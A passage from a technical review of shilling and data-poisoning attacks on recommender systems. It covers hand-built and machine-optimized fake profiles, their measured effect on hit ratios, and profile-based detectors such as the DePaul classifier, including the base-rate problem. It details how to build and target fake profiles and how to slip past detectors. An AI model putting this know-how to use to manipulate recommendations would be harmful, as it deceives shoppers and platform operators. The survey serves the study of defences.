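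The segment attack looks unremarkable when its effect is averaged over all users, partly because most of them are unaffected. If 10% of users see a shift of 0.6 and the rest see none, the average shift is 0.06. An operator who judged the danger by that average would miss an attack that reached exactly the people most likely to buy.

Mobasher and colleagues also tested how narrowly an attacker has to target users, comparing those who had liked any one, any two, or any three of the horror films. They measured how often the target appeared in the top 17 recommendations (1% of the catalogue). The effect grew as the group got narrower, but it was already strong for people who had liked only two. They got similar results with Harrison Ford fans, so the attack was not specific to horror.

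This undercut the advice to rely on item-based filtering. A later journal article by the same group, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), concluded that both kinds of algorithm were highly vulnerable to specific attacks.

### Larger and different data

All these figures come from MovieLens, a film site run by a university, whose data differ from a big shop's in ways that matter. Genuine users had filled 6% of the ratings table in the smaller data set and about 4% in the larger one, far more than is usual in a shop, and the smaller set includes only people who had rated at least 20 films. Williams also had to assume that nobody had already attacked the site.

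The attacks were simulations on stored ratings, so no user saw the altered lists, and the results leave out any effect those lists might have had on later ratings. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people shifted their own ratings towards the prediction the system showed them, even when it was wrong. On a live site, genuine users might therefore give a pushed film inflated ratings, which would then influence others. The simulations would understate the effect of such an attack, but overstate the effect of one that an operator noticed and reversed within a day.

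Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, repeated the exercise on another small sample, this one of Netflix ratings from 4,000 genuine users for 500 films. Their fake profiles gave 250 of the films the highest rating and imitated genuine ratings for the rest, with as many blanks as genuine profiles had. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. A nearest-neighbour algorithm was again easy to distort, much more so than two methods based on probability models.

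These attacks were much bigger than the ones above and had a different aim. Yan and Van Roy measured the distortion of predictions across all films, because an operator doesn't know which items an attacker cares about. They proved that for some algorithms this average distortion stays within a limit set by the fraction of fake profiles and the number of ratings the user has given. They also warned that the limit doesn't protect any particular item. Suppose an attack changed the prediction for only one film out of 500, but moved it across the entire scale. If people rated all the films equally often, the distortion by their measure would be only about 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the attack would be enough for someone who wanted to promote only that film.

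Some conclusions change with the data set. In *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019), the most active MovieLens users resisted attacks better than less active ones, but the reverse was true on the review site Yelp. Protecting occasional users first would therefore help on MovieLens but misdirect effort on Yelp.

The size and density of the ratings table also matter. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) covers attacks that directly alter a trained model's internal numbers instead of adding fake profiles. These attacks were weaker on denser tables and stronger on larger ones, as earlier work had found for hand-built fake profiles. If that holds generally, results from the dense MovieLens tables understate the danger to a large shop.

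On a site with 7.5 million users, percentages are a poor guide to how many profiles an attacker would need. An attack size of 1.3% would mean about 100,000 fake profiles, but a new film may have only seven ratings, however many users the site has. Under user-based filtering, those seven people and Eve's 100 profiles would be the only possible neighbours when the system predicts any user's rating of that film. For an established film, the number of genuine raters grows with the site, so Eve would need many more profiles.

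A large catalogue makes Eve's attack harder, however. If she rates 50 random products out of a million, her profile will have almost nothing in common with anyone else's, and the system will ignore it. She would have to rate an enormous number of products, which is conspicuous, or rely on best-sellers, which may not make her profiles similar enough to those of the people she wants to reach. Even if she raises her product's predicted rating, the product may still fail to reach people's recommendation lists, as happened in most of the crawling experiments.

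## Fake profiles computed by machine learning

The attacks described so far follow rules that researchers devised by reasoning about how recommenders behave. Since 2016, researchers have also used algorithms to compute the ratings. The attacker states a goal, such as getting Eve's book onto as many top-ten lists as possible, and the algorithm searches for the fake profiles that come closest to achieving it.

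### Two nested problems

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, set up this search for matrix factorization. Let $R$ be the genuine ratings, $F$ the fake ones, $\theta$ the numbers that the recommender learns in training, and $L$ its training error. If the attacker wants the highest hit ratio $h_t$ for target item $t$, the problem is

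$$\max_{F}\; h_t\big(\theta^*(F)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(F)=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L(\theta;\,R,F)$$

The right-hand part is the operator's problem, which is to find the numbers that best fit all the ratings, genuine and fake. The left-hand part is Eve's problem. Her budget allows a certain number of profiles with a certain number of ratings each, and she wants the fake ratings that give her book the highest hit ratio in the trained recommender. The operator's problem sits inside Eve's because she has to solve it for each set of fake ratings before she can score that set.

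Eve can replace $h_t$ with other goals. Li and colleagues defined one for raising the target's predicted ratings and another for changing all the predictions as much as possible, to sabotage the system. They also combined the two, with a minus sign on the second, so that the attack promotes one item while disturbing the other predictions as little as it can.

An attacker cannot test every possible fake profile. With 20 filler items chosen from 1,682 films and five possible ratings for each, there are about $10^{60}$ of them, and testing even one means retraining the recommender. Attackers usually calculate instead how the result would change if each fake rating rose slightly, adjust the ratings in the direction that helps them, and repeat.

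This is difficult because ratings come in whole stars and an item is either on a list or off it, so a tiny change to a rating usually doesn't change any list. Researchers therefore let the fake ratings take any value during the calculation, round them at the end, and replace the hit ratio with a smoother measure.

The other difficulty is that a fake rating affects people's recommendations only through training. Eve needs to know how the rating changes the model's parameters, and then how those changes affect the recommendations. The second step is easy, but an exact answer to the first requires keeping the parameters from every step of training, which takes a lot of time and memory.

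### Shortcuts

Li and colleagues avoided this by using an equation that the model's numbers satisfy once training has finished. In matrix factorization, let $y_i$ be the numbers for item $i$, $x_u$ the numbers for each person who has rated it, and $z$ the numbers for the fake profile. The equation gives the effect of a fake rating $w$ as

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial w}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u}x_u x_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1}z$$

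where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the numbers small, $I$ is the identity matrix and the sum covers everyone who has rated the item, including the fake profile. The more ratings an item already has, the larger the sum and the smaller the effect. Suppose there is only one factor, everyone's interest in it is 1, and $\lambda$ is negligible. One fake rating then has an effect of 1/8 on a film with seven genuine ratings and 1/2,655 on a film with 2,654. This helps explain why items with few ratings are the easiest to push. It is only an approximation, since it holds the genuine users' numbers fixed, while real training would adjust them too.

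*Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) describes a different shortcut, which is to train the model as usual but trace the effect of the fake ratings through only the last step.

Both calculations require a model to work on. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings. They defended this as a worst case, arguing that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. An attacker without this knowledge can instead train a substitute recommender, compute fake profiles that work against it, and hope they also work against the real system. As their substitute, Tang and colleagues used a version of matrix factorization that is quick to train.

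Li and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on MovieLens data with 138,000 users and 20 million ratings. In one, each profile rated random films. The other kept the profiles close to genuine rating habits, which made it slightly less effective. Both did more damage than profiles that gave random ratings to random films. This was a weak baseline, because even the hand-designed random attack chooses its ratings more carefully. The experiment showed that the optimization works, but not whether it beats a good hand-designed attack.

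### Aiming at the top ten

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, thought that the 2016 attacks were weak because they tried to change predictions across the whole ratings table. Their own attack tries to minimize

$$\sum_{u\in S}\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u} g\big(\hat r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,t}\big),\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

Here $\Gamma_u$ is user $u$'s top-ten list, $\hat r_{u,i}$ is the predicted rating of a listed item, $\hat r_{u,t}$ is the predicted rating of the target, and $b$ is 0.01. The function $g$ is close to 1 if the listed item has a higher predicted rating than the target and close to 0 if it has a lower one. A lead of 0.05 points gives about 0.99. For each user, the inner sum therefore roughly counts the listed items ranked above Eve's book.

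The set $S$ contains 400 genuine users, picked because their ratings matter most to the predictions for the target. To find them, Fang and colleagues used influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a prediction would change if one training example disappeared, without training the model again. For user $k$'s rating of item $j$, the estimated change is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla\hat r^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{k,j}$$

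where $|E|$ is the number of ratings. Reading from the right, $\nabla\ell_{k,j}$ is how hard that rating pulls on the model's numbers, $H^{-1}$ describes how easily the numbers move, and $\nabla\hat r$ is how much the prediction responds when they do. Adding up the changes for all of a person's ratings gives that person's influence.

In the last step, the algorithm uses the 20 items with the highest computed ratings as filler items. It then discards those ratings and draws new ones around each item's average, so that the profile looks normal. The result is the older average attack, except that the algorithm chooses the filler items.

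Fang and colleagues tested it on reviews from Yelp (11,534 users and 25,229 items) and on music ratings from Amazon (8,844 users and 15,442 items). In both datasets, genuine ratings covered less than 0.2% of the possible user-item pairs, much less than in MovieLens. The recommender used matrix factorization, and the attacker knew everything about it. The table gives the average hit ratio for ten random target items. The 2016 rows show the disguised version of Li and colleagues' attack.

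| Data and attack | 0.3% attack size | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, no attack | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Yelp, 2016 attack | 2.6% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 64.3% |
| Yelp, 2020 attack | 6.4% | 22.6% | 44.2% | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| Music, no attack | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Music, 2016 attack | 1.4% | 10.2% | 19.9% | 35.9% | 57.3% |
| Music, 2020 attack | 5.4% | 15.2% | 25.7% | 41.7% | 60.2% |

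On Yelp, 58 fake profiles (0.5% of users) put a randomly chosen item on 22.6% of users' recommendation lists, 150 times as many as before the attack. So matrix factorization is vulnerable to an attacker who designs profiles specifically for it, though Ekstrand and colleagues had expected it to be harder to manipulate.

The newer attack's advantage was largest when there were few fake profiles. At an attack size of 0.3%, it reached two to four times as many users as the 2016 attack, but at 5% it reached only about 5% more. Choosing the 400 influential users added little compared with optimizing over all users, which did slightly better on Yelp at an attack size of 0.5%, with 23.0%. Optimizing over 400 users picked at random gave only 16.5%. Fang and colleagues didn't compare their attack with the random or average attack. Their profiles are so close to average-attack profiles that this second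 comparison would have isolated the value of choosing the filler items by computer.

The formulation also applies to recommenders that don't use matrix factorization. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) applies it to nearest-neighbour systems, and Fang and colleagues extended theirs to a recommender that takes random walks through the network of users and items. On the random-walk recommender, choosing influential users improved an existing attack only slightly. On Yelp, it raised the hit ratio from 13.6% to 15.1% at an attack size of 0.5%, and didn't raise it at all at 3%.

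### Profiles generated by neural networks

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, built fake profiles from genuine ones. Their attack, AUSH, picks a random user as a template and keeps some of that user's ratings as filler. A neural network then adds ratings for one to three selected items, and the target item gets the highest rating. AUSH is related to O'Mahony's sampling attack, which copies whole profiles.

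AUSH is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces the fake profiles, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from genuine ones. The generator also learns to reproduce the template users' actual ratings, and to rate the selected items highly so that the profiles reach people who like those items. Its training never measures the effect on a recommender, so AUSH avoids the nested problem.

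The researchers added 50 fake profiles to each of three data sets: the smaller MovieLens set, film ratings from 780 FilmTrust users, and ratings of car products from 2,928 Amazon users. Two of the four recommenders they attacked used matrix factorization, one of them with a neural network. The other two were autoencoders, neural networks that compress a row or column of the ratings table and then rebuild it with the blanks filled in.

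AUSH's best result was against the autoencoder that works on users' rows. It put the target on 20% of MovieLens users' lists, compared with 2.3% for the average attack and less than 1% for the other hand-designed attacks. Against the same recommender on the car data, the segment attack reached 22% and AUSH only 0.5%.

Lin and colleagues concluded that AUSH was generally the strongest attack, but the hit ratios support this only in part. They compared the attacks on each combination of recommender, data set and type of target (random or rarely rated), 24 in all. Among all users, AUSH had the highest hit ratio in eight combinations, none of them on the car data, and a hand-designed attack had the highest in 15. Among users who already liked the selected items, AUSH did better, with the highest hit ratio in 14 of 24.

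Two years later the same group brought back the nested problem. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, introduced Leg-UP, whose generator learns from the effect of its profiles on a substitute model. It tries to maximize

$$\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_{u,t}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\hat r_{u,j}}}$$

which rises when the target's predicted rating grows relative to the predicted ratings of all the other items $j$. The substitute model trains on the genuine and fake ratings together, and the gradient comes from Tang and colleagues' last-step shortcut.

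Leg-UP also changes how the attack converts computed preferences into star ratings. AUSH rounded them at the end, so a preference of 0.85 out of 1 became five stars in every fake profile. Leg-UP learns separate cut-offs for each profile, so the same preference might become four stars in a stricter one. Because this rounding is part of the optimization, the algorithm can allow for the errors it causes. Against one matrix factorization recommender, learned cut-offs raised the hit ratio from 0.8% to 25% on MovieLens but made almost no difference on FilmTrust.

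Leg-UP was tested on seven data sets and six recommenders, three of them neural. Each attack again used 50 profiles, now about as long as the average genuine profile (4 to 90 ratings). Leg-UP had the highest hit ratio in 30 of the 42 combinations, the segment attack in eight, and Tang and colleagues' attack in two, although that attack had no limit on the length of its profiles. Two general-purpose generative networks never had the highest hit ratio. The segment attack, which dates from 2005 and needs only a list of what a group likes, therefore did better than every learned attack except Leg-UP.

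Removing the discriminator made Leg-UP more effective against all six recommenders on MovieLens, in one case raising the hit ratio from 18% to 56%, but less effective against all six on the sparse car data. So making profiles look genuine can weaken the attack, but doesn't always.

### A single fake profile

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) reduces the attack to one fake profile that rates at most 50 items. The method represents the data as a network that links each user to the items they have rated or bought. It then chooses the fake user's links from a few popular items and the items that the target's genuine raters also rated.

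They tested it against seven recommenders, using the same car data, Amazon's home-improvement products (1,208 users) and the music site Last.fm (1,892 users). The hit ratio here is for a list of 50 items, which is much easier to get onto than a top ten.

Across 21 combinations of recommender and data, one fake profile put the target on between 0.7% and 64% of users' lists. It did better than any rival method using one profile in 19 of the combinations. In 16 of them, it also reached at least half as many users as the best rival did with 50 profiles. When every method used 50 profiles, a learned attack came first in 17 combinations, but the plain random attack came first in two. One of those was against a neural recommender on the home-improvement data, where its hit ratio was 88%.

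These data sets are tiny, which helps explain how one profile could have such a large effect. The average home-improvement product had about three ratings, so a single fake one is a large addition. The profile could also stand out, since the average genuine user in the car data had rated seven items and a full-length fake profile would be seven times as long. In the case where Huang and Li's profile reached 48% of lists, a single random profile reached 30%. They don't report hit ratios without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of either figure the attack caused.

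### How much the attacker has to know

AUSH, Leg-UP and the single-profile attack are all designed for an attacker who can see who rated what. Lin and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption because sites such as Yelp publish their users' reviews. But seeing individual pages doesn't give an attacker the full table of ratings. Hand-designed attacks mostly failed in Aiolli and colleagues' crawling experiments, which leaves open how learned attacks would perform.

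Fang and colleagues tested their attack by giving the attacker only some of the genuine ratings, beginning with those closest to the target item in the network of users and items. The attack grew weaker as the attacker saw fewer ratings, but it still outperformed the 2016 attack. Hiding the number of factors in the recommender made little difference. The attacker still knew that the recommender used matrix factorization, which is a large part of what an outsider would have to guess.

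In Leg-UP's experiments, the attacker lacked that knowledge too, since the substitute model differed from the recommenders under attack. The fake profiles often worked anyway, but their effect varied widely between recommenders. On MovieLens, 50 of them put the target item on 86% of recommendation lists in one matrix factorization system, but on only 1.5% in an autoencoder that works on the item columns of the rating matrix.

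Lin and colleagues also tried other substitutes and reported that the choice usually mattered little. But on the home-improvement data, when they attacked an autoencoder that works on users' rows, profiles computed with one substitute reached 0.4% of lists and profiles computed with another reached every list. Against a neural recommender called NeuMF, profiles from either substitute reached at most 2% of lists. An attacker who can't see the real system couldn't know beforehand which of these results to expect.

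### User attributes and written reviews

Many recommenders use more than ratings. If a system also uses age, gender or occupation, a fake profile needs those details too, and its ratings should fit them. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, extended Leg-UP to such systems. Their method borrows the attributes of genuine users and generates ratings to match.

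Wang and Du added 50 profiles with at most 36 ratings each to the smaller MovieLens data set and measured how often the target film appeared in users' top-five lists. None of the five target films appeared on any list before the attack. For the easiest film to push, two versions of the new method reached 57% and 52% of lists, and a version with Leg-UP's original kind of network reached 30%. They didn't compare their method with any hand-designed attack.

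The effect depended on how the recommender combined its inputs. The experiments included two versions of NeuMF built to use attributes. One merges a person's attributes and ratings at the start, and fake profiles put a film on 13% of its users' lists. The other also lets the attributes affect the prediction directly, so the ratings count for less, and the attack put a film on 0.5% of lists. Even then, the attack worked on these systems only with the profiles from certain rounds of training.

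When Wang and Du removed the attributes and added the same profiles to recommenders that use only ratings, the attack failed completely. They had expected this and concluded that the attack succeeds only if the substitute handles attributes much as the real system does. Tailoring profiles to one kind of recommender can therefore make them useless against another, whereas the segment attack has some effect on many kinds.

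Attackers can also fake written reviews. Wang and Du describe a 2025 attack by Yang and colleagues that generates a review to match each rating, using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model draws on retrieved text as it writes. Such reviews could affect a text-reading recommender in ways that ratings alone can't. None of the experiments above attacked a recommender built on a language model, so their hit ratios are weak evidence of how such a system would respond.

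## Detecting fake profiles one at a time

An attacker wants the largest effect from the fewest profiles, which gives the operator a way to look for fake ones. People rate whatever they happen to have watched or read, while Eve picks every rating for its effect on a prediction. She also can't see the whole ratings table, so her imitation of a person will contain mistakes. Williams, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues at DePaul University therefore expected fake profiles to have different statistics from genuine ones. Eve could try to avoid detection by departing from the known attack models, but those models work well because researchers derived them from the recommendation algorithms, so departing from them should weaken each profile. She would then need more profiles, and larger attacks are easier to notice.

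Genuine users with odd tastes can look like attackers, so Williams thought it unrealistic to expect any method to classify every profile correctly. The aim was to make attacks weaker and less likely to succeed while doing little harm to genuine users.

### Turning a profile into a few numbers

A program can't easily learn to recognize fake profiles from the raw ratings. Each profile in the smaller MovieLens dataset has 1,682 possible entries, nearly all of them blank, and the training examples would have to cover every attack model aimed at every possible target. Researchers therefore summarize each profile in a few numbers, called attributes. Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed some of the best-known attributes in 2005, and the DePaul group added more.

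Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures how far a person's ratings are from each item's average, and counts the gap more heavily when few people have rated the item:

$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|P_u|}\sum_{i\in P_u}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

Here $P_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$, and $n_i$ is its number of ratings. If a film has seven genuine ratings that average 2.57 and Eve adds a five-star rating, the average rises to 2.88 and her rating adds 2.12/8, or 0.27, to her profile's sum. A genuine user who is one star away from the average of a film with 400 ratings adds only 0.0025. Random filler items also raise RDMA, because a film picked at random usually has fewer ratings than one somebody chose to watch.

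A weighted variant, WDMA, divides by $n_i^2$ instead of $n_i$, so in the same example Eve's rating counts about 5,000 times as much as the ordinary one, up from about 100 times.

The next attribute, DegSim, is the average similarity between a profile and its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{DegSim}_u=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in N_k(u)} w_{u,v}$$

where $N_k(u)$ is the set of those neighbours and $w_{u,v}$ is the Pearson correlation. Fake profiles can have unusual values in either direction. Long random-attack profiles are less similar to most people than a genuine user would be, while average-attack profiles are suspiciously similar to one another. Williams used two versions. One averages over 450 neighbours, about half the users. The other, DegSim′, uses only the two nearest and reduces the similarity if the two profiles share fewer than 963 films. Few genuine users have rated that many, so a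 high value requires two very long profiles that agree.

Length variance compares the number of ratings in a profile with the average number $\bar n$:

$$\text{LengthVar}_u=\frac{\big||P_u|-\bar n\big|}{\sum_{v}\big(|P_v|-\bar n\big)^2}$$

The denominator is the same for every user, so the attribute ranks users by how unusual their profile length is. It should expose any attack that uses very long profiles, such as those in Lam and Riedl's experiments.

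Two other attributes come from the attack models themselves. To look for the average attack, the program supposes that one of the user's five-star items is the target $t$ and all the others are filler. It then computes how closely the filler ratings follow the item averages, and repeats this for each possible target:

$$\text{MeanVar}_u=\min_{t}\;\frac{1}{|P_u|-1}\sum_{i\in P_u\setminus\{t\}}(r_{u,i}-\bar r_i)^2$$

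This is the filler mean variance. Since the average attack copies item averages, its profiles should have a low value. (For nuke attacks, the program tries the one-star items as targets instead.)

Filler mean target difference (FMTD) is for attacks that use extreme ratings. The program puts all of a user's five-star items in one set, $T$, and everything else in another, $F$, and compares the average ratings:

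$$\text{FMTD}_u=\left|\frac{\sum_{i\in T}r_{u,i}}{|T|}-\frac{\sum_{i\in F}r_{u,i}}{|F|}\right|$$

It then subtracts the average FMTD of all users. In a segment attack the two sets average 5 and 1, so the difference before that subtraction is 4, the largest possible. A love/hate profile gives the same result when $T$ holds the one-star items, as would a genuine user who gives only fives and ones.

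### How much each number reveals

Williams compared the attributes by information gain, which is the amount by which an attribute reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. If $S$ is the set of all profiles and an attribute divides it into groups $S_j$, then

$$\text{Gain}=I(S)-\sum_j\frac{|S_j|}{|S|}\,I(S_j),\qquad I=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the fraction of fake profiles in the set. In a 5% attack, one profile in 21 is fake, so $I(S)$ is 0.276. No attribute can have a larger gain than that, and one that reaches it separates fake from genuine profiles perfectly.

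The table gives the results for 5% attacks, averaged over 50 target films and eight filler sizes from 3% to 100%.

| Attribute | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment | Love/hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.249 |
| WDMA | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| DegSim (450 neighbours) | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| DegSim′ (2 neighbours) | 0.103 | 0.177 | 0.101 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
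| LengthVar | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.267 |
| MeanVar | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| FMTD | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.276 | 0.276 |

FMTD reached the maximum against the segment and love/hate attacks, so it alone was enough to identify every fake profile in them. RDMA and WDMA were useful against every attack, and were among the best after length variance against the random, average and bandwagon attacks. DegSim was more informative against the random and bandwagon attacks, while DegSim′ was more informative against the average, segment and love/hate attacks.

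MeanVar was designed to detect the average attack but did badly at it, with a gain of only 0.093, lower than against any other attack in the table. One likely reason is that average-attack ratings scatter around each film's average, much as genuine ratings do. MeanVar was much better at detecting the segment attack, whose filler ratings are far from the films' averages. Giving one star to a filler film that averages 3.6 contributes a squared gap of 6.8, far more than most genuine ratings do.

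Length variance looks like the best general-purpose attribute, with an average gain of 0.267 over eight filler sizes. No single gain can exceed 0.276, so the gain was at least about 0.2 even for the shortest profiles. But a profile with 51 ratings is not unusually long or short for MovieLens. The most likely explanation is that every fake profile in an attack had the same length, so a narrow range of lengths contained nearly all of them. An attacker could remove this clue by varying the lengths.

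### The DePaul classifier

No single attribute covers every attack, so the DePaul group combined attributes in a supervised classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell fake profiles from genuine ones. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2006), in *Classification features for attack detection in collaborative recommender systems*, found that including attributes derived from the attack models worked better than earlier general detection algorithms. Williams's study from the same year has the fullest results.

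Williams split the smaller MovieLens data set into halves for training and testing, and labelled all the original profiles as genuine. Williams then added 19 simulated push and nuke attacks to the training half, with filler sizes from 3% to 100%. The program computed the genuine users' attributes once, with the first attack, and for each later attack added only the fake profiles' attributes. Fake profiles made up 10.5% of the final training examples. For the segment attack, the classifier trained on profiles aimed at Harrison Ford fans and was tested on profiles aimed at horror fans.

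The classifier used 15 attributes:

- Six were general: RDMA, WDMA, an unaveraged version of RDMA, length variance, DegSim and DegSim′.
- Six looked for the average attack, with three for pushing and the same three for nuking. They were MeanVar, a version of it that uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, and the variance within the profile.
- Two were FMTD for pushing and FMTD for nuking.
- One, target model focus, measured how often the item that looked like a profile's target also looked like the target of other profiles.

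The last attribute uses information about other profiles, but the classifier still classifies each profile separately. The recommender completely ignored any profile labelled as fake. Williams also considered reducing a suspicious profile's weight in proportion to the probability that it was fake, but found that removing the profile worked better.

Williams, Mobasher and Burke (2007), in *Defending recommender systems*, compared three learning algorithms and got the best protection from a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between genuine and fake profiles.

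A variant of the classifier also identified the type of attack. It was 97.4% accurate on the training data when Williams repeatedly held back a tenth of it for testing, though calling every profile genuine would have scored 89.5%. It mostly erred by confusing the random and bandwagon attacks, which differ only in a few best-sellers.

### What it caught and what it missed

Sensitivity is the share of fake profiles a detector catches, and specificity is the share of genuine profiles it leaves alone. For push attacks with an attack size of 1%, sensitivity stayed above 70% at every filler size and specificity between 97% and 99.5%. The classifier easily caught random and bandwagon profiles, even short ones. It caught long average and segment profiles easily too, but had more trouble with short ones. Results for nuke attacks were similar, but sensitivity dropped more for short profiles.

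Williams then fixed the filler size at 3%, where detection was hardest, and varied the number of fake profiles. Sensitivity to the random, average and bandwagon push attacks was highest when the attack was small and fell slowly as it grew. RDMA helps explain why, since a large attack makes its own ratings look normal. One fake five-star rating for a film with seven genuine ratings adds 0.27 to the sum, as shown above. With 47 fake fives, the film's average rises to 4.7, so each fake rating is only 0.3 away from it. That difference is divided by 54 ratings, so each fake rating adds about 0.006.

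The segment and love/hate attacks showed the opposite pattern. The classifier missed most of these profiles when the attack was very small and caught more as the attack grew, because the profiles are so similar that a larger group of them stands out. The failure on small attacks is puzzling, since the extreme ratings in a segment profile don't depend on how many such profiles there are. Information gain may be too optimistic here, because Williams computed it for one attack at a time, while the classifier needed a single set of rules for all of them.

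Missed profiles matter only to the extent that they change recommendations. With a filler size of 3% and no detection, a 5% attack raised the target's predicted rating by 1.4 points. Filtering removed much of the effect of average and random attacks. It also did better than the 2005 algorithm by Chirita and colleagues, except when the attacks were very large. That algorithm cut the rating shift from small average attacks by half or more.

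The segment attack was more dangerous. At very small sizes it already affected horror fans' predictions about as much as a 5% average attack, and the classifier did worse against it than the older algorithm did. At an attack size of 3% the classifier almost neutralized it, and the protection lasted until the attack became very large. The classifier was also weaker against the love/hate attack than against other nuke attacks. So Eve's best option against this detector was a small attack on a narrow group, which also takes the least effort to carry out.

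### Why short profiles are hardest to judge

Most of the attributes are averages over a profile's ratings, which are unreliable when there are few ratings. Suppose a person's ratings typically differ from the films' averages by one star. The average squared gap is then about 1, but it varies by chance by about 0.2 over 50 films and by only 0.03 over all 1,682. An average-attack profile that follows the item averages a little too closely will therefore stand out after a thousand ratings but not after fifty.

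Short profiles are also normal. Of the 50 test users Williams drew from MovieLens, 22 had rated between 20 and 50 films, so an attacker who rates 51 films looks like one of them. Chirita and colleagues tested their 2005 algorithm on profiles with a rating for every item. *A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments* notes that the algorithm fails on sparse profiles.

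Short profiles were also the most effective in Williams's average attacks, but the recommender in those tests lacked the standard correction for small overlaps. When Williams added the correction and kept the classifier, the largest prediction shift from any 1% average or random attack was 0.06, compared with 0.86 against the basic algorithm. The correction limits the effect of short profiles, which the classifier identifies poorly, and the classifier catches most of the long ones. Williams warned that the combination might work less well against attacks built on popular films.

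### The cost to genuine users

Williams ran the classifier on genuine profiles alone to measure the harm it does when nobody is attacking. It removed about 3% of them. The recommender's mean absolute error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772, which was not a statistically significant increase.

An average over all users can hide a larger loss for a few. If the whole increase of 0.003 fell on 3% of users, their predictions would be worse by 0.1 stars on average. The loss is probably uneven, because the classifier's mistakes aren't random. RDMA is high for people who rate obscure films and disagree with the few others who have seen them. Length variance is high for enthusiasts who rate thousands of items. People with unusual tastes depend on the few others who share them, and the classifier is likely to remove those others. Obscure films would also lose some of their few genuine ratings, which would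 make them easier to push.

The loss is worse if the operator closes flagged accounts, because customers will notice that they can't log in but may not notice that their ratings are excluded from other people's predictions.

### The base-rate problem

When fake profiles are rare, even a detector with a small error rate can flag more genuine accounts than fake ones. Suppose a site has a million accounts, 1% of them fake, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 genuine accounts, or 49,500. Only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged accounts are fake.

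That last figure is the detector's precision, the share of flagged profiles that really are fake. If $p$ is the fraction of accounts that are fake,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

Here is the same calculation for other detectors, all with 95% sensitivity, on the same site of a million accounts.

| Fake accounts | Specificity | Fake accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
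|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 9,500 | 29,700 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

Raising sensitivity barely helps. A detector that caught all 10,000 fake accounts with 95% specificity would still have a precision of only 17%. Precision depends mainly on specificity, which has to exceed about 99% before most of the flagged accounts are fake. If there is no attack, every flagged account is genuine.

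The DePaul classifier had the same problem on a smaller scale. A 1% attack on 943 users adds nine fake profiles, but at 97% specificity the classifier would also flag about 28 genuine users. Its precision would be 24% even if it caught all nine fakes. Williams had used precision in earlier work but switched to sensitivity and specificity here because specificity measures the share of genuine users the recommender can still learn from. Specificity is the right measure for recommendation quality, but an operator deciding whether to close an account needs precision.

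Rarity also makes the classifier harder to train. If 1% of the examples are fake, a program can be right 99% of the time by calling everything genuine. Yang, Xu and Cai (2015), in *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, argued that this made ordinary supervised methods too "dull". They instead used a form of boosting, which trains many simple classifiers in turn, each concentrating on the examples earlier ones got wrong. It outperformed a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and standard boosting on the smaller MovieLens data.

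*Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, describes another remedy, SVM-TIA. It creates artificial examples of fake profiles near the boundary between fake and genuine ones, then trains a support vector machine on the balanced data. To reduce the number of genuine users wrongly identified as fake, it then checks whether the flagged profiles share a likely target. This check matters because balancing the training data doesn't make fake profiles any more common on the actual site.

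### Detectors that read the titles

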